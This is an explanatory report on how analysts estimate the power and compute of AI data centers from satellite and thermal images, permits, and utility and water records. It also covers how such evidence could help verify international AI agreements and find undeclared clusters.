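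FAS checked Khazna's announcements about a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, against images of the site. In October 2024, Khazna announced that the 100 MW data center would open by the third quarter of 2025. On April 21, 2025, it reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 showed that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna has since postponed completion of the first phase to December 2026. FAS notes that the company might define "steel structures" differently, but the images clearly showed that the original opening date was unrealistic.

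The second case in the FAS report is xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1. In 2024 the local utility published an annotated image that listed one substation's capacity as 150 MW. A third substation of about the same size later appeared nearby, and FAS inferred that it could also supply 150 MW. This was broadly consistent with the utility's own figures, although the first of the two substations was supplying 142 MW. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now estimates 340 MW of IT power.

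At the same site, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, more than twice the 15 that xAI's permits covered, according to FAS. After public complaints, xAI began removing turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Comparing the number of turbines with a permit is more reliable than estimating compute because it requires no conversion factors.

Announced plans warrant even more caution. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks more than 350 proposed campuses of over 100 MW. It forecasts that companies will build half of them and that half of those will reach their planned capacity, and concludes that only 25% of the planned power will be in use. This figure omits the power at sites that open but fall short of their planned capacity. If those sites reached half of it on average, the share would be about 38%.

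### What heat images show

Ordinary images show cooling equipment but not whether it is running. A thermal satellite measures infrared radiation from warm surfaces. According to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* (2025), the British company SatVu released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5-meter resolution. SatVu says the image shows which rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards are active.

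At this resolution, a satellite can distinguish one of Omaha's large tower fans from its surroundings. It can't distinguish the individual small fans on a chiller, but it can show whether the whole unit is warm. That could reveal when a new hall starts up, or whether a site its owner describes as idle is running.

A thermal image doesn't directly show how much power a site uses, because the satellite measures surface temperatures and most of the heat leaves in moving air. Carrying away a gigawatt with air that warms by 10°C takes about 100 tonnes of air per second. An analyst would still need the kind of equipment model that Epoch AI uses to estimate the power. Heat also doesn't identify the work being done, since a bitcoin mine and an AI cluster with the same cooling equipment and load would look much the same.

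The Rockdale image is probably from 2023, because SatVu's first satellite failed in December of that year. Its replacement, HotSat-2, has been in orbit since March 30, 2026. But one satellite can't watch every site continuously, and clouds block both thermal and ordinary images. FAS treats thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research.

### Electricity and water records

Electricity records can show how much power a site uses, which analysts can only estimate from images. But these records are often private, and they don't exist for power that a site generates itself. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, reported that Colossus 2 had no utility power in mid-May 2026. The company counted about 59 turbines in satellite images, with a total capacity of roughly 1.3 GW. At a peak PUE of 1.35, that would support about 960 MW of computers, close to Epoch AI's June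 figure.

The air permit for the same power plant would have been misleading on its own. Mississippi regulators had approved 41 permanent units totaling about 1.2 GW, but xAI had installed none of them. Their planned capacity was nearly the same as that of the temporary plant, so an analyst using only the permit could have got roughly the right total by coincidence, and one who added the two together would have roughly doubled it.

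Grid connections can be just as unclear. On November 29, 2026, Musk wrote that a new connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federal power company, would add almost a gigawatt to Colossus 2. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that TVA has given no capacity, date or route for the line, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. Until TVA publishes more, the new substation and transmission towers will be better evidence than statements from Musk or TVA.

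Water records give a useful estimate of a site's compute only if the analyst knows how the site is cooled. A site that uses a million liters a day could have about 21 MW of computers if its cooling towers take in 2 liters per kilowatt-hour, or about 350 MW at Amazon's average of 0.12 liters.

For a site with cooling towers, though, daily water records could answer questions that images can't. On a hot day, the Omaha building would evaporate about 7.6 million liters of water if it shed 210 MW of heat, but only about 2.8 million if it shed just the heat from 79 MW of computers. The two cases would be easy to tell apart from a meter reading, even without knowing exactly how much water the operator drains.

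As dry cooling spreads, water records lose most of this value. Abilene's loops need only about 1,100 gallons of maintenance water a day, roughly the use of four American households. With cooling towers, the site would evaporate about 7,000 times as much. A utility's records might still show the first filling, which would indicate when a building was getting ready to open. Later readings would be almost useless for estimating how hard the computers were working.

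The heat and most of the fans remain visible, but warmer cooling liquid reduces the amount of equipment needed. When the air is 25°C, liquid entering a dry cooler at 42°C is 17 degrees warmer than the air, while liquid at 55°C is 30 degrees warmer, so a site using the hotter liquid needs about 40% fewer coolers for the same heat. Analysts will have to update their models as new chips arrive, or they will underestimate the compute at the newest sites.

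Dry cooling also makes a site's power supply more informative, because chillers need extra turbines or transformers that an analyst can count. The loss of water records is therefore a bigger problem for measuring how much a site runs than for estimating its capacity.

### Checking sites that a country has declared

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an inspector two tasks. The first is to check that the computing a country has declared follows the rules. The second is to check that the country has no undeclared large-scale computing, either at a data center the inspector already knows about or at one nobody has found.

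Outside evidence can help check whether a declared site's stated size is plausible. Suppose a country declares 200 MW of IT power. With an error factor of 1.4, an estimate could fall anywhere between about 143 and 280 MW even if the declaration were accurate, so a single estimate could not reveal that the site was 20% larger than declared.

Changes over time are easier to verify. If the site has 120 chillers in one image and 150 of the same model in the next, its cooling capacity has grown by a quarter, whatever the capacity of each chiller. An agreement could therefore require countries to report new cooling equipment, and inspectors could compare the reports with images.

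Images would not show the owner replacing the chips inside a building. If Google filled the first Omaha building with the chips Epoch AI assigns to the third, the first building's compute would nearly triple at the same power. A limit on a site's power is therefore easier to check from outside than a limit on its compute.

An outside observer also cannot tell whether a cluster is training a new model or running a finished one. Baker and colleagues note that even direct measurements of power use indicate the type of work only coarsely. For declared sites, they propose security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters inside the data center. A power meter beside the servers relies on the same link between computing and heat as a thermal satellite, but its measurements are far more precise. Installing one requires the host's consent,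 and much of the proposed technology still needs development.

### Finding sites that a country has not declared

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Six rely partly on visible or infrared satellite images: those by Baker and colleagues, Wasil and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues; a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues; *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues; and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* by Scher and Thiergart (2024). All six except Baker and colleagues' proposal also use power consumption data. The remaining two, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, use neither and depend more on controls over chips and developers.

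Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 MW are mostly detectable, while smaller ones are much harder to find. A 10 MW site can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters and typically has cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3% of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so towers beside a building that small look unusual. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket.

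The 10 MW figure comes from one image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer in 2025. It recognized every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, the largest of which used 3.2 MW. Since the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Dry cooling might raise the limit, because a 10 MW site needs only about six chillers like those at Colossus 2, and six chillers stand out less than an array of cooling towers.

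A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 ordinary buildings would also leave inspectors with 1,000 false alarms to rule out. This may explain why FAS, writing about human analysts using commercial images, considers satellites better for following known sites than for finding new ones. Clymer's result shows that software can recognize a large site in an image, but not how well it would search a whole country.

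Power records could help narrow the list, if utilities cooperate. A data center draws a large, steady load, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A steady load of 10 MW is therefore a reason to look at an image of the building, but it is not enough to identify an AI cluster.

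A detection limit in megawatts also corresponds to more compute as chips become more efficient, so the largest cluster that satellites might miss will grow unless detection improves. Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 MW as equal to 10,000 H100-equivalents. But 10 MW of IT power supports about 14,000 at the density Epoch AI estimates for the third Omaha building, and about 51,000 at the density it projects for the fifth.

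Several proposals set thresholds far below what satellites can detect. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s, about 1/600 of the detectable size. *A Narrow Path* would require a license above 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 50 H100-equivalents if the threshold refers to 8-bit operations. Only the higher limit in *Keep the Future Human*, a ban above 10²⁰ operations per second (about 50,000 H100-equivalents), is clearly within the range satellites can detect.

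All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site, and concealment lowers confidence in them whatever the site's size. Teague and colleagues think undersea data centers are a comparatively unlikely way to evade an agreement, but they don't rule them out.

Most researchers therefore give heat and images a supporting role. Baker and colleagues list satellite and infrared images among 15 supplementary mechanisms. They consider these mechanisms too limited or too easy to get around to complete a task alone. They expect whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence to be more useful for finding undeclared sites.

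Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips instead of buildings, because few factories can make advanced AI chips and developers can increasingly train models across several smaller clusters. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 US homes, which they consider too little to be a useful signal. They report that computing per watt improves 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a cluster with the same computing power would draw about 2.3 MW two years later.

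But chip records can be incomplete too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them, and knowing the owner doesn't always reveal where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring data center construction as well, and think it may be enough for domestic regulation, where the government faces less determined opponents. A country could also use satellite images before any agreement exists, because they require no permission.

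### Whether physical limits narrow the search

Monitors searching for large clusters can't rule out a region because it is hot or dry. Developers have already built in dry West Texas and humid Malaysia, and a search that left out such regions would miss some of the largest sites.

Power narrows the search more. A gigawatt cluster needs a high-voltage connection, a large gas supply or its own power plant, and these are easier to map than possible building sites. Monitors could start near major substations, pipelines and power plants. Existing clusters are concentrated in a few regions, but their locations are weaker evidence of where a country would build a new one.

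Reducing the search area may not save much. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometers. FAS gives prices for commercial satellite images from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so one complete set would cost at least $120 million. A monitor could spend far less by first looking for cleared land and large new buildings in the free 10-meter-resolution images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. Buying detailed images of 1,000 suspicious places at $2,000 each would then cost $2 million. Sorting through those places would probably take more effort than scanning the whole country for them.

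The time it takes to build a large site also makes it easier to detect. The sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took, or were projected to take, between one and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt, so even a monthly check would give at least 12 chances to notice the largest projects. Images taken before the roof goes on can also show the floor layout, which FAS suggests could help estimate how many rows of racks a hall will hold.

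These advantages apply mainly to frontier clusters. A site of a few megawatts doesn't need a new power plant or transmission line, and far more places can supply it with water and electricity. Physical limits therefore do little to narrow the search for the small sites that satellites are most likely to miss.
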